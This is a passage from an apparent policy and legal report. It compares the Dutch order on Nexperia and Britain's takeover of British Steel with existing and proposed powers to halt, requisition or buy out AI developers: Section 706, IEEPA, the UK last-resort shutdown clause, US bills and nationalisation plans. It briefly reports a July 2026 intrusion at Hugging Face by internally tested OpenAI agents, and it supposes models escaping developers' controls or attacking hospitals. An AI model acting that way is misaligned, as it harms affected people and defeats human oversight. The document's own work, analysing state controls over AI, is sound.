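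Karremans signed the order when Europe had no shortage of Nexperia's chips. In *Vragen gesteld door de leden der Kamer* (Verouden, Kouwenhoven and colleagues, 2025), three members of parliament asked him which emergency he was relying on. He answered that the Act requires only a conceivable emergency, not a specific one in prospect, and that a serious threat to the country's economic security can count. He argued that if the factories left Europe, another disruption like the Covid-19 pandemic could cut off the supply completely. He had considered other measures and found none that would protect the factories and know-how directly.

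*A Crash Foretold*, a post on a Wolters Kluwer arbitration blog, argues that the minister's use of the Act stretches a law meant for war, the threat of war and related circumstances. The words "in preparation for" support the minister, because a power to prepare for a shortage is useless if it can be used only once the shortage has begun. But on his reading the Act would cover almost any manufacturer whose departure might one day cause harm, and it is hard to see on what basis a court could limit it.

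The timing also raised suspicions. The United States had just announced a rule that would extend its export restrictions to companies such as Nexperia because of their Chinese ownership. Wolters Kluwer suggests that the Dutch may have acted under American pressure. Karremans told parliament that he had acted without instructions from any country.

He kept the order secret because he feared that publicity would speed up the transfers. But he contacted Germany and the United Kingdom very early, since Nexperia has important factories in both and he needed their help to supervise compliance there. With such help, a Dutch order could work in a friendly country. The order became public on October 12, after others disclosed it.

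### The suspension of the chief executive

The minister's order was separate from a court case that began the next day, though news reports often conflated the two. On October 1, several Nexperia directors asked the Enterprise Chamber, the division of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal that handles disputes within companies, to investigate the company. The judges suspended the chief executive the same day and confirmed the suspension a week later. They also appointed a temporary director with a casting vote and placed all but one of Nexperia's shares under an administrator.

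The judges saw good reason to doubt that the chief executive had run the company properly. Their concerns included conflicts of interest, risks to the company's finances and attempts to dismiss staff and fellow directors improperly. The Dutch government says it neither decided on the court's measures nor was responsible for them. But it joined the case to explain its own order, and the judges also considered the chief executive's failure to keep agreements with the ministry, so the two proceedings involved some of the same facts.

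The court's measures went much further than the minister's because they changed who made the decisions, while Karremans could only veto them. The court did not expropriate anyone, however. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal's *Enterprise Chamber orders investigation at Nexperia* explains that the shares still belong to Wingtech's subsidiary, Yuching Holding, which has temporarily lost its voting majority. The court left Yuching one share so that it could attend shareholders' meetings and receive information.

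### China's export control and the shortage of car chips

Nexperia makes most of its silicon wafers in Germany and the United Kingdom, then ships them to China, Malaysia and the Philippines, where workers cut them into chips, package them and test them. Neither stage is much use without the other. The head of Nexperia's Chinese arm told Yicai Global that about 70 per cent of the company's shipments came from one plant in the Chinese city of Dongguan before the dispute (*Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute*, 2026).

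On October 4, four days after the Dutch order, China began to require a licence for deliveries from Nexperia's Chinese sites. Nobody knew how the licensing would work, and applications took a long time. Customers ran short, and some had to stop production. *Europe's chip crisis* (2026), by the law firm CMS, describes a shortage across the global car industry. The plants in Malaysia and the Philippines kept working normally, but they could not replace the one in Dongguan.

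On November 1 the United States and China announced an arrangement for exports to resume. Karremans suspended his order on November 19, 50 days after issuing it. His reasons were that China seemed to be granting licences, that a suspension would help the talks, and that Nexperia showed no sign of continuing the transfers. He also drew confidence from the court's measures. Nexperia still had to tell him if it moved equipment or know-how between its sites.

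This did not return control of Nexperia to Wingtech. The chief executive remained suspended and the administrator still held the shares. According to the law firm Orrick's *China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law in Action* (2026), the minister had not revoked the order. The first version of *Netherlands Hands Back Control of Chip Maker Nexperia to Chinese Owner* (Calatayud and Kirby, 2025) implied that Wingtech had regained control, and Dow Jones corrected it.

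The order was neither a clear success nor a clear failure. If Karremans was right about the transfers, it kept factories in Europe that would otherwise have left. But he had issued it to protect Europe's chip supply, and within a week it had helped to interrupt that supply. Karremans told parliament that he had considered the possible consequences beforehand but declined to say whether he had expected the interruption.

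### The plants outside Dutch control

In February 2026 the Enterprise Chamber ordered a full investigation of Nexperia and kept its measures in place. The court described a rift between the company's Chinese divisions and its European and South-East Asian divisions that had severely disrupted production and led to many legal and financial disputes.

The Dutch parent company formally owned the Chinese subsidiaries, and a parent can normally replace the directors of a subsidiary that ignores its instructions. In Dongguan, however, this works only if the local staff obey the new directors or Chinese officials and courts force them to. The officials whom the Dutch court had appointed at Nexperia had neither the staff's obedience nor Chinese enforcement. They say that Wingtech and the local managers separated the Chinese companies from the group, and that Wingtech now controls them.

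The European side still had the wafers the Chinese plants needed, and stopped supplying them. This hurt the Chinese arm without bringing it back under control. *Nexperia China bounces back with global launch after Dutch wafer ban* (Zhang, 2026), an article in the state-run China Daily, reports that the Chinese arm moved to mass production on larger wafers in less than 11 months. The company gave that account itself at a product launch, but Yicai also reported in September that the Chinese arm had rebuilt a supply chain and resumed work in Dongguan.

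Evertiq's *Nexperia books $1.18bn in one-off losses after losing control of Chinese units* (2026) attributes the 2025 losses to the split, in which Nexperia lost five subsidiaries. Its revenue that year was $2.04 billion. The remaining business has begun to recover. Its revenue was $389 million in the third quarter of 2026, up 9.3 per cent from the previous quarter, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia grows revenue for another quarter without its Chinese units* (2026). That is still about 25 per cent below the quarterly average for 2025. The company is adding capacity in Malaysia and the Philippines and with outside manufacturers.

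Each side has also sued in the courts it trusts. In August 2026 a court in Dongguan froze Nexperia's stakes in the five subsidiaries at the request of Wingtech, which is seeking 8 billion yuan in damages. Evertiq's *Chinese court freezes Nexperia assets worth €270 million* (2026) values the stakes at 2.14 billion yuan. Nexperia is seeking $2 billion from Wingtech and three other defendants over what it calls a rival supply chain in China, according to Li's *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain* (2026). The litigation has grown since July, when the Chinese and Dutch governments agreed to create what Xinhua's *China, Netherlands agree to help firms resolve Nexperia dispute* (2026) calls "a favorable environment" for a settlement.

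On November 11 the Enterprise Chamber ordered Wingtech to stop obstructing Nexperia. Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026) reports the terms, based partly on Wingtech's filings. Wingtech had seven days to withdraw two claims in China, one for an end to the Dutch investigation and the other for all of Nexperia's shares free of charge if the investigation went on. It must also let the court-appointed officials approach possible investors. Most breaches carry a penalty of €5 million each or per day, up to €300 million in total.

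Wingtech says it will appeal and that the ruling has no legal effect in China, according to Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026). The penalties may still matter to Wingtech because Nexperia is its most valuable asset in the Netherlands, but a Dutch fine cannot force a manager in Dongguan to allow access to the site.

The dispute may end in a formal division of the company. Wingtech says the officials proposed a "Two Circles" structure, in which Wingtech would keep the Chinese companies and outside investors would take a controlling stake in the rest. Wingtech called this expropriation. The officials reply that they are not trying to expropriate anyone, are not currently preparing to sell a majority stake and do not want to divide Nexperia. The company is already split roughly along the lines Wingtech describes.

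### Wingtech's treaty claim

A foreign owner can have a remedy that a domestic owner lacks. Many countries have signed investment treaties promising to treat each other's investors fairly and to compensate them for expropriation. An investor who thinks a government has broken its promise can often take the claim to an international tribunal instead of the country's own courts. The tribunal can award damages but would not normally order the government to return a company.

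Wingtech gave the Dutch government notice under the treaty between China and the Netherlands on October 15, 2025, which started a six-month period for settlement. Techzine's *Wingtech demands billions from the Dutch due to Nexperia interference* reports that Wingtech later put its losses at more than $8 billion and that experts consider full compensation unlikely. The figure is about four times Nexperia's 2025 revenue.

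Wingtech could argue that the order was an indirect expropriation, in which a government leaves the owner with title but takes away the substance of ownership. Tribunals ask whether the owner has suffered a "substantial deprivation" of its rights. This can happen when a government runs a company's daily business or replaces its managers. According to Wolters Kluwer, Wingtech would struggle to meet this test because the order only gave the minister a power to veto decisions, and there was no sign that he had used it. The court did more to remove Wingtech from control by replacing the chief executive, but this is harder to blame on the government because the court acted at the request of Nexperia's directors.

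A claim of unfair treatment requires less interference with an investment than a claim of expropriation. Wingtech could argue that no reasonable investor expected a dormant wartime law to apply to a peacetime dispute about management. The government could answer that the law already existed when Wingtech bought Nexperia. Even if the minister misapplied the law, that might not be enough for a breach, because some tribunals have required blatant disregard of the law or bad faith. Wolters Kluwer doubts that the order met that standard. Wingtech could also rely on its treaty right to move capital freely, since the order might have prevented it from moving machinery and patents out of the Netherlands.

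The treaty has no exception for national security, although some newer treaties do. The Netherlands would need to rely on the general defence of necessity in international law, which requires a grave and imminent danger and no less restrictive way to avert it. Karremans's argument that the Act covers a merely conceivable emergency helps him under Dutch law, but it would hurt this defence because he would have to show that the danger was imminent.

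### British Steel: control in a day

British Steel's works at Scunthorpe, in northern England, has the last blast furnaces in Britain that make new steel from raw materials. Jingye, a Chinese steelmaker, bought the company in March 2020 for about £53 million, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese owner of British Steel seeks compensation after state takeover* (2026). In March 2025 British Steel said it was losing around £700,000 a day and began consulting its staff about closing the furnaces. Ministers offered to help pay for raw materials, but the two sides could not agree on conditions.

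The government had little time because a blast furnace has to burn continuously. If the coal and ore run out and the furnace cools uncontrollably, the iron inside solidifies, and restarting the furnace can be impossible or ruinously expensive. Jingye could have closed the works permanently by not ordering more coal and ore.

Parliament came back from its Easter break on Saturday, April 12, 2025, and passed the Steel Industry (Special Measures) Act in one day. The Act lets ministers direct a steel company to keep using equipment that has stopped or might stop, if they consider this in the public interest. If the company disobeys, ministers can do anything with the equipment that the company could do, and officials can enter the site by force. Managers who disobey without a reasonable excuse risk prison.

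Jingye kept its shares but could no longer decide whether to keep the furnaces running. The arrangement resembles the American coal seizures of 1943, with the important difference that the British government's dispute was with the owner. British ministers avoided President Truman's 1952 mistake by going to the legislature first, which they could do because it was able to act before the coal ran out.

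The government took control quickly and effectively. The furnaces were in England and could not be moved, the workforce wanted them to stay open, and the people who knew how to run them were already there. Ministers mostly needed to buy coal and ore and pay the bills.

### The running costs and the failed talks

The National Audit Office, which examines government spending for Parliament, put those bills at about £377 million by the end of January 2026, or roughly £1.28 million a day. At that rate, they would have reached almost £590 million by the transfer in July, about eleven times what Jingye had paid for the company.

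Meanwhile, the government and Jingye negotiated over a sale for more than a year. Jingye stressed how much it had invested in the business, a sum British Steel had put at more than £1.2 billion before the takeover. The company described the compensation on offer as "virtually zero", according to *China's Jingye Group demands full compensation from UK over British Steel nationalization* (2026) in the Chinese state-run outlet Global Times.

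The Act of April 2025 kept the furnaces running but probably made it harder to agree on a price. Before it passed, every day of delay cost Jingye money. Afterwards taxpayers, who had no part in the negotiations, paid to run the furnaces, so Jingye could hold out for a better price. Ministers had no urgent reason to raise their offer either, because the furnaces were safe.

By June 2026, before it lost its shares in British Steel, Jingye had begun formal consultations under Britain's investment treaty with China. In mid-July ministers ended the talks by using a second law, the Steel Industry (Nationalisation) Act, to transfer British Steel to the state. The government said this would save thousands of jobs and secure British-made steel for construction and defence.

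### What a loss-making steelworks is worth

The transfer of British Steel's ownership did not settle what Jingye was owed. ChinaTechNews' *U.K. owes compensation for British Steel losses* (2026) reports that an independent evaluation will determine whether the government pays Jingye anything.

That answer is defensible, because a buyer pays for future profits and British Steel's own figures showed heavy losses. Anyone taking over the works would also have taken on its debts and obligations to its staff. Jingye replies that it rescued a company on the brink of collapse, made it profitable within a year and went on investing. This shows that it was a serious owner, but a furnace can be worth less than was spent on it. If the works had no prospect of profit, it would be worth only what its land, stock and usable equipment could be sold for, minus the company's debts.

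The valuation will depend heavily on what the valuer assumes about public support. When the British government nationalised the failing bank Northern Rock in 2008, the law required the valuer to assume that all state support had been withdrawn and that the bank had gone into administration, a form of insolvency. He concluded that the shares were worth nothing. The shareholders argued that the assumptions had determined the result in advance, but they lost in the British courts and then in the European Court of Human Rights.

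British Steel is similar in that public money kept it running between April 2025 and July 2026. Jingye has little claim to any value that money created. But ministers controlled the business during those 15 months, so it would be unfair to charge Jingye for losses caused by their decisions. Valuing the company as it stood just before the first takeover would avoid both problems, but the price would be very low because Jingye was then preparing to close the furnaces.

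Jingye's other route is the 1986 treaty, which entitles the owner of a nationalised investment to compensation based on its real value just before the nationalisation became public knowledge. If the two sides cannot agree on the amount within six months, the investor can take that question to arbitration. Jingye's claim is simpler than Wingtech's because nobody disputes that the state took Jingye's shares, but the amount owed is difficult to settle. A tribunal might reject an assumption that Parliament had imposed on the valuer, but it would still be valuing a company that lost money.

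On August 25, Jingye again publicly called for "adequate compensation for all of the group's losses" and warned that the government's conduct could deter other foreign investors (Arnoldi, 2026, *Chinese steelmaker Jingye warns UK government may deter more international investment*).

### Where the plants were

The British and Dutch governments had broadly similar aims, but only the British government controlled all the facilities it needed, which were at Scunthorpe. With German and British help, the Dutch could protect Nexperia's wafer factories, but not the plant in China that finished most of its chips. China had a reason to retaliate and could use that plant to do it.

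A leading AI developer is likely to resemble Nexperia more than British Steel. It may serve its models from rented data centres in several countries, and its home government can give orders only to the company and to machines on its own territory. Nexperia's Chinese arm took most of a year to replace its European wafers, whereas a foreign subsidiary that held a copy of a model's weights would not need supplies from its parent and could keep running the model for as long as it had enough chips. Contacting other governments early, as the Dutch did with Germany and the United Kingdom, would therefore matter even more for an AI company, but it would work only in countries that shared the home government's concern.

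### Applying the British Steel sequence to an AI company

British ministers took control of British Steel at once, tried to negotiate, and left the price for later when the talks failed. A government facing a dangerous AI system might find this attractive, because taking control does not depend on negotiating or settling a price. Parliament would not need to value an AI company before turning off its model, just as it did not need to value British Steel before acting to keep the furnaces burning.

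The later steps would be harder to apply to an AI company. British ministers could plausibly say that Jingye had lost little, because it had wanted to close the furnaces itself, but nobody could say this of an AI company that was making a profit or that investors valued at hundreds of billions of dollars. The valuer would also have to decide whether the government could lawfully have banned the company's model without paying, a question that did not arise at Scunthorpe. Suppose the company has $15 billion of chips and buildings, and a buyer would pay $200 billion for it as long as it could go on selling its model. If the valuer assumes that the government could have imposed such a ban, the company may be worth little more than $15 billion. Otherwise, the state could owe the full $200 billion. Parliament could write the assumption of a lawful ban into an Act, as it did for Northern Rock, subject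 to human rights law and any investment treaty, but Congress could not reduce the price below the just compensation that the Fifth Amendment requires.

Stopping the business would also change the bargaining. At British Steel the state took over the losses, and the owner could afford to wait. An AI company that the state had shut down would lose revenue every day while its customers moved to competitors and its researchers took other jobs. It would want a quick settlement or injunction, and it would have the money to fight for either. Unlike at British Steel, the government would get no output for its spending. If it had taken possession of the company, it might have to pay for staff, security and rented computers that earned nothing.

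Scunthorpe's workers had good reason to cooperate, since the takeover saved their jobs. An AI company's staff might expect to lose their jobs in a takeover, and many would hold shares whose value it had just destroyed. They might then be less willing to help officials find copies of the model.

The British Steel case is good evidence that, when the danger is obvious and the facility is in one place, a legislature can act in a day to give the state control and leave compensation to be settled later. The case is of little use for estimating how much the state would end up paying, because Jingye's claim is for a steelworks it had been preparing to close, and the claim was still unsettled more than a year after ministers took control.

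## Powers to shut down or take over AI companies, existing and proposed

British ministers needed a new Act to take charge of British Steel. An American president could stop an AI company without waiting for a new law if an existing statute gave him the power. The two statutes most likely to apply deal with communications networks and foreign economic threats, but Congress wrote neither for AI, and both have large gaps. Members of Congress and of the British Parliament have proposed new powers to halt AI systems, and some politicians and writers want the state to own part or all of the companies.

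### Section 706 of the Communications Act

Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934, headed "War powers of President", lets a president close communications facilities or put them under government control. A president can close a radio station after proclaiming a national emergency, a disaster or a state of public peril, but can close a wire facility only after proclaiming that the United States is at war or under threat of war. Congress added the wire provision in January 1942, seven weeks after the attack on Pearl Harbor.

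JURIST's *No Congressional Approval Needed* (2025) warns that the section gives a president sweeping powers in wartime or a national emergency. That is true for radio, but most data reaches a data centre through fibre-optic cables, which fall under the stricter wire provision and its requirement of at least a threat of war. A model that a hostile government was using to attack the power grid might meet that requirement, but one that malfunctioned in an American laboratory would not obviously do so.

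After the proclamation, the President can order a facility to close and have its equipment removed, or let a government department use or control it. The section requires just compensation only for use or control. The President determines the amount and certifies it to Congress. An owner who thinks it too low receives 75 per cent and can sue for the rest, as Cors did over his tug.

If the President only closed a facility, its owner could still bring a claim under the Fifth Amendment, but the gold-mine ruling would weaken the claim unless officials also took the equipment away.

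It is doubtful whether a data centre counts as a wire facility. The *Communications Act 1934* (1934) defines wire communication as sending writing, signals, pictures or sounds by wire or cable, together with all facilities and services "incidental to such transmission". The government could argue that a chatbot receives questions and sends answers by cable, and that the definition expressly includes receiving and delivering communications. But a data centre's main purpose is to compute the answers, and a training run may go on for weeks without exchanging a message with any customer. The Federal Communications Commission, which enforces the Act, has distinguished communications from data processing since the 1970s. Following the tariff ruling, a court would probably want clearer wording before it let a president close a data centre under a law about telegraphs and telephones.

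Officials would have a firmer basis for shutting down the cables and network equipment that connect a data centre to the outside world. If they found every link, this would stop the model from serving customers or attacking other computers. But the model could keep running inside the building, and any other companies using the same connections would lose them too.

A company that disobeyed an order under section 706 would risk a fine of only $5,000. An individual could be imprisoned for up to a year, or up to 20 years if they intended to injure the United States or help a foreign nation.

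### Emergency economic powers

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which President Trump used for his tariffs, also lets a president block transactions after declaring an emergency over a largely foreign threat, even in peacetime. If a Chinese developer were renting chips in a Virginia data centre to train a dangerous model, the president could order the cloud company to stop serving the developer the same day. He could also bar American banks and chip suppliers from dealing with it. Unlike section 706, which covers only the cables, an IEEPA order would apply to the computing service itself.

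IEEPA is much less useful against an American company, because its main blocking power requires a foreign interest in the property. The government could point to a developer's foreign investors and customers, since officials have long interpreted "interest" broadly. But it would still have to show that the threat came largely from abroad. That claim would be plausible if foreign hackers had stolen the model, but much less so if the model had escaped the company's controls.

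The Act also exempts information and informational materials, except for some exports controlled under other laws. In 2020 two federal judges relied on this exemption when they blocked restrictions on TikTok. An AI developer could argue that its model's answers are information too. The government might reply that it was restricting a computing service or a hacking tool. The courts have not settled how the exemption applies to AI.

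IEEPA does not normally let officials take possession of property either. It allows confiscation only when the United States is in armed hostilities or has suffered a foreign attack, and only from foreign people, organisations or countries that the President links to the hostilities or attack. The Act has no general compensation provision, and courts have usually refused to treat asset freezes as takings. A president could use it quickly and cheaply to cut off a foreign developer, but would need another law to occupy an American developer's data centre.

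### The British "last-resort" amendment

In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed adding a shutdown power to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which updates the country's rules on protecting essential computer systems. He worked on the amendment with a campaign group, according to ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*. Eleven other MPs, including two Conservatives, sponsored it.

The UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) would have let ministers make regulations giving the Secretary of State, the senior minister responsible, "last-resort powers" to order the shutdown of a data centre, or of an AI system that a data centre was using or deploying. Even if the clause had passed, the powers would not have existed until ministers made the regulations.

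The Secretary of State would need reasonable grounds to believe that three conditions applied:

- something had compromised the security or operation of an important computer network;
- an AI system that a data centre was using or deploying had caused or contributed to this;
- the compromise posed a catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk means a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to essential services, serious damage to national security or defence, or severe, large-scale harm to human life. If a widely used model began breaking into hospital computers and shutting them down, a minister could probably act before anyone died. The power would not apply if a test had only shown that the model could do this, because no network would have been compromised yet.

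The clause also defines a system as "used or deployed" only if it is available to a substantial number of people in the United Kingdom or to providers of essential services. This would exclude a developer's secret internal model, even one that had escaped and attacked a power company. An attack by an internal model is a realistic risk, since the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face came from agents that OpenAI was testing internally.

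Sobel's clause had more thorough preparation requirements: data centre operators would have to install the technical means to carry out a shutdown, set up secure channels for the minister's orders and hold regular emergency exercises. After a shutdown, they would have to report on the incident and take steps to prevent another before reopening. Failing to meet these requirements would be a crime. The minister would have to report each shutdown order to Parliament within seven days and try to arrange a debate in both Houses.

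#### Court challenges and compensation

The minister would not need a judge's permission. If officials believed that an operator was breaking the preparation rules, or was about to, they could close its premises or turn off its systems themselves. They would then have to give written reasons and tell the operator that it could apply to the High Court. The court could confirm, change or cancel the requirements, and it could order compensation.

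The clause neither guarantees compensation nor sets a formula for it. It also links the High Court application to these enforcement measures, not to the original shutdown order. An operator could therefore ask for payment if officials had closed its building, but one that obeyed the order at once might have no clear way to do so under the clause. The operator that obeyed could still seek judicial review, the ordinary procedure for challenging a minister's decision, but British courts rarely award damages just because a decision was unlawful.

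Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, proposed a revised version in the House of Lords, listed in the UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026), dated August 14. It would extend the preparation rules to companies that deploy AI systems on a substantial scale, as well as data centre operators, with up to two years in prison for breaking them. It would also partly close the gap on internal models, because an emergency could involve any AI system "operating from data centres". The minister could then shut the data centre even if the public had never used the model.

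The revision kept the High Court's power to order compensation but introduced a drafting mistake. Clement-Jones added a subsection on penalties, which changed the numbering of the later ones, and did not update the references to them. As a result, the duty to tell operators about their right to go to court refers to the penalties instead of the power to close premises. Parliament could easily correct this mistake.

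#### The government's position and the outcome

The House of Commons debated the Bill on June 16, four days after the US order against Anthropic. Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) records votes on only three amendments, and Sobel's was not among them. The Bill then went to the Lords without it.

In September the Cabinet Office, which leads on AI safety, rejected the idea. A spokesperson told the BBC that blocking models in Britain "would not prevent them being developed or misused elsewhere", according to Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026). Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, also thought that switching off access would do little to protect people from superintelligent systems built in the United States.

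They are right that Britain could not stop an American developer this way. But closing a London data centre might help if a model running there were disrupting British hospitals, even if other copies existed abroad. Clement-Jones made a similar point when he called the power a "vital safety net", according to ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*.

The government also expected the Bill to give it a broad power of its own. In February it told MPs that the Bill's national-security directions would let it require a regulated organisation to take any "necessary and proportionate" action against a threatened compromise, as Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Seventh sitting) Debate* (2026) records. The Bill regulates data centre operators, so the government could presumably direct one to switch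 machines off. This power would be wider than Sobel's because it would not need an actual compromise, but it lacks his requirement to install the equipment and practise using it beforehand.

A week before the rejection, *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026) reported that ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that posed serious national-security risks. In October they proposed a different addition to the Bill. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) describes it as a broad power to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and make them test their models, with penalties for refusal. Smith objects that Britain depends on foreign models, and cites research finding that developers had delayed or withheld 7 per cent of releases in the UK compared with the United States. This is a reasonable objection to routine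 inspections, but developers would have less reason to avoid the UK if ministers used the power only during an attack.

The Bill had not become law by early December. The Commons considered the Lords' amendments on November 24, and the Lords were due to return to the Bill on December 7, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). A shutdown clause like Sobel's is unlikely to pass without government support.

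### The American bills of late 2026

In September, Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, asked the US Senate for unanimous consent to advance his shutdown bill, the AI Emergency Button Act, but another senator blocked it, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). One objection is enough to defeat such a request, so the block is weak evidence that Congress has refused to give a president this power.

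Transformer's December comparison, *The strongest AI bills yet*, covers three broader proposals. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models:

- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would provide for evaluations and a power to block models, but no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer released an advanced model.
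- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would also let the government limit how fast models' capabilities grew. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

The MONITOR Act would shift the burden of delay to the developer, whose model would stay off the market while officials decided whether to approve it. In June 2026, Anthropic had already released its models, so officials had to act quickly and customers lost a service they were using. Requiring approval for release would not by itself stop a company from using a model internally. The SAFE AI Act comes closer to addressing this, since it would put government evaluators inside companies and could limit the development of more capable models.

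Unless Congress added a right to payment, a developer whose model the regulator blocked would have to seek compensation under the Takings Clause. An approval requirement would probably weaken its claim, because a company that built a model knowing it might not get permission could hardly argue that a refusal upset its reasonable expectations.

### Proposals for public ownership

#### Senator Sanders's plan

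Senator Bernie Sanders's 2026 plan would have the federal government take half the stock of the major AI companies. Supporters of public ownership can argue that developers trained their models on the work of millions of people, who will also bear much of the harm if AI destroys jobs or causes a disaster. Half the shares would give the public a large part of the profits. If the shares carried votes, the government could also use them to oppose a dangerous project without declaring an emergency.

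The Volokh Conspiracy correctly objects that the plan would be a taking. But courts would probably accept that it serves a public purpose, so it would be unconstitutional only if the government did not pay. Half of Anthropic alone would cost over $450 billion at the company's 2026 valuation.

Congress might try to avoid paying compensation by calling the transfer a tax that companies paid in shares. Courts do not normally treat taxes as takings, but they might not accept the label if the law took a half stake in a few named companies. A tax on owning shares would also raise a constitutional dispute over whether Congress must divide it among the states by population.

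With exactly half the votes, the government could block many decisions but not necessarily win them, so a divided board might fail to stop a training run. A government that expected billions in dividends would also lose money whenever it halted a model.

#### Spencer Ackerman's case for nationalisation

The journalist Spencer Ackerman goes further, arguing for nationalising AI companies with almost no payment. The best argument for a very low price is that much of these companies' value consists of expected profits from a technology the government may have good reason to restrict. It seems perverse to pay investors for those profits if the public has to take over the business because it is dangerous.

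American courts award market value, however, which reflects the profits a buyer would expect the company to make lawfully. A token sum would be lawful only if the company were worth very little. Officials might try to lower its value by banning its model before buying the company. A court could accept the lower price if the ban was a genuine safety measure, but it might ignore the fall in value if the ban was a step towards the purchase. In *Miller*, landowners could not charge the government for an increase in value that its own project had caused. By the same reasoning, the government should not profit from a decrease that it caused as part of its plan to buy the company.

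Refusing to pay could also slow the takeover. Courts do not normally block a taking that Congress has authorised if the owner can sue for compensation later. If Congress barred that lawsuit to save money, the owners would have a much stronger case for an injunction.

#### Federal stakes in AI companies

The idea of federal stakes in AI companies also came up in Washington in June 2026, the month of the order against Anthropic. The chipmaker Intel had provided a model in August 2025, when it agreed to give the government about 10 per cent of its shares, largely in return for grants that officials had not yet paid out. If a company agrees to such a stake, the government avoids a takings claim and could give the public a share of the profits for far less than Sanders's plan would cost.

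A stake of that size would not let officials stop a model. The government took no seat on Intel's board and agreed to vote with the board on most matters. A "golden share", which carries a veto over particular decisions, would be more useful. The government obtained one in US Steel in June 2025, when a Japanese company bought the steelmaker, and can use it to block moves such as shifting production abroad. A similar share in an AI developer could let the government veto a model's release or the start of a large training run.

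The company would have to agree to this, but its consent might not be fully voluntary if the same officials could keep its products off the market. The government would also be regulating a company in which it had invested, so competitors would have reason to doubt that it was judging everyone's models by the same standard.

#### Adam Thierer's case against government control

Adam Thierer, a policy analyst at the free-market think tank R Street Institute, opposes government control of AI. He has long argued for "permissionless innovation", the idea that people should be free to try new technologies unless there is strong evidence of serious harm. On this view, state ownership would be especially damaging because it would replace competing companies with one organisation that had little reason to innovate and a lot of power it could abuse. Strict control of AI would also require officials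 to monitor a lot of ordinary computing.

Events in 2026 give this argument some support. The Pentagon threatened Anthropic for refusing to remove limits on military use, and a government that owned the company could have removed those limits without a dispute. Stopping one model might therefore require giving officials access to a very powerful tool.

Thierer's argument is much stronger against permanent ownership than against a short halt order. Competition does little to help a hospital while a model is attacking its computers, and a company may not stop voluntarily if its rivals keep going. A halt order with a high threshold, a fixed end date and quick court review would meet many of his concerns, but not all of the halt powers include those safeguards. None of the ownership proposals would meet his objection to concentrated power.

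### The powers and proposals compared

| Power or proposal | Trigger | Who decides | Speed | Court review | Compensation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 706, wire facilities | Proclaimed war or threat of war | President | Possibly within hours | Owner can ask for an injunction or sue over payment | Promised for use or control, but not closure |
| IEEPA | Declared emergency over a largely foreign threat | President | Possibly the same day | Courts check that the order fits the Act | No general promise |
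| British last-resort clause, both versions | AI-related compromise posing a catastrophic risk | Secretary of State | Fast, once regulations and equipment are in place | High Court after enforcement; otherwise judicial review | High Court may order it |
| FRONTIER Act | Dangerous model | New Commerce Department regulator | Depends on setting up the regulator | Probably ordinary review of agency decisions | Takings claim, unless Congress adds a right to payment |
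| MONITOR Act | Planned release of an advanced model | New Commerce Department regulator | Blocks release until approval | Probably ordinary review of agency decisions | Takings claim, unless Congress adds a right to payment |
| SAFE AI Act | Dangerous model or excessive growth in capabilities | New Commerce Department regulator | Most measures start after 18 months | Probably ordinary review of agency decisions | Takings claim, unless Congress adds a right to payment |
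| Sanders's plan | No emergency needed | Congress | Slow, since it needs a new law | Courts can review the taking and its price | Market value, if it is a taking |
| Ackerman's nationalisation | No emergency needed | Congress | Slow, and slower if a court blocks it | Injunction more likely if owners cannot sue for payment | Almost none proposed; the Fifth Amendment requires market value |
| Agreed federal stake | Company's consent | Government and company | Depends on negotiations | Limited, unless someone disputes the deal's legality | Whatever the parties agree |

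## Requisition against negotiated buyout as a way to stop an AI system quickly

A government that wants to stop a dangerous AI system can order the company to halt, requisition its property or negotiate a buyout. Judging by the earlier cases, a halt order is the quickest and cheapest, but it leaves the model's weights with the company. To get the weights, the government has to seize them or persuade the company to hand them over. Persuasion usually takes longer, and whether the delay is acceptable depends mostly on what the system might do in the meantime.

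### The three routes compared

No government has yet requisitioned or bought an AI developer to stop a model, so much of this comparison relies on cases involving steelworks, mines, a laundry and a chipmaker.

| | Halt order | Requisition | Negotiated buyout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Hours: Anthropic withdrew two models the evening it received the June 2026 order | About a day to take possession, as at Air Associates, but far longer to get results from a hostile company | Months or more: British ministers and Jingye talked for over a year without agreeing on a price |
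| Legal authority | A statute, though officials may never have to defend their reading of it: Legion's lawsuit ended without a ruling | A statute that clearly allows seizure, which Truman lacked in 1952 | The owner's consent and lawful funding, as in the Intel deal, which drew largely on unpaid grants |
| Cost to the state | Often nothing, as with the gold mines | Rent or market value, as with Kimball Laundry | Whatever the owner accepts: Jingye rejected terms it called "virtually zero" |
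| Staff cooperation | Likely if the company expects to reopen: Anthropic built a new safeguard during the June halt | Poor if managers resist, as at Montgomery Ward | Probably the best, since a company can promise its staff's help, as Anthropic did to end the June order |
| Control of the weights | Little: the June order left every copy with Anthropic | Good on the premises but poor abroad, where the Dutch could not control Nexperia's main finishing plant | Depends on the terms: the Intel deal gave the government shares but no control |
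| Reversibility | High: Fable was available again within three weeks | Mixed: Truman returned the mills at once, but Kimball Laundry said it had lost its customers | Low once key people have left: Air Associates fell behind under its new managers |
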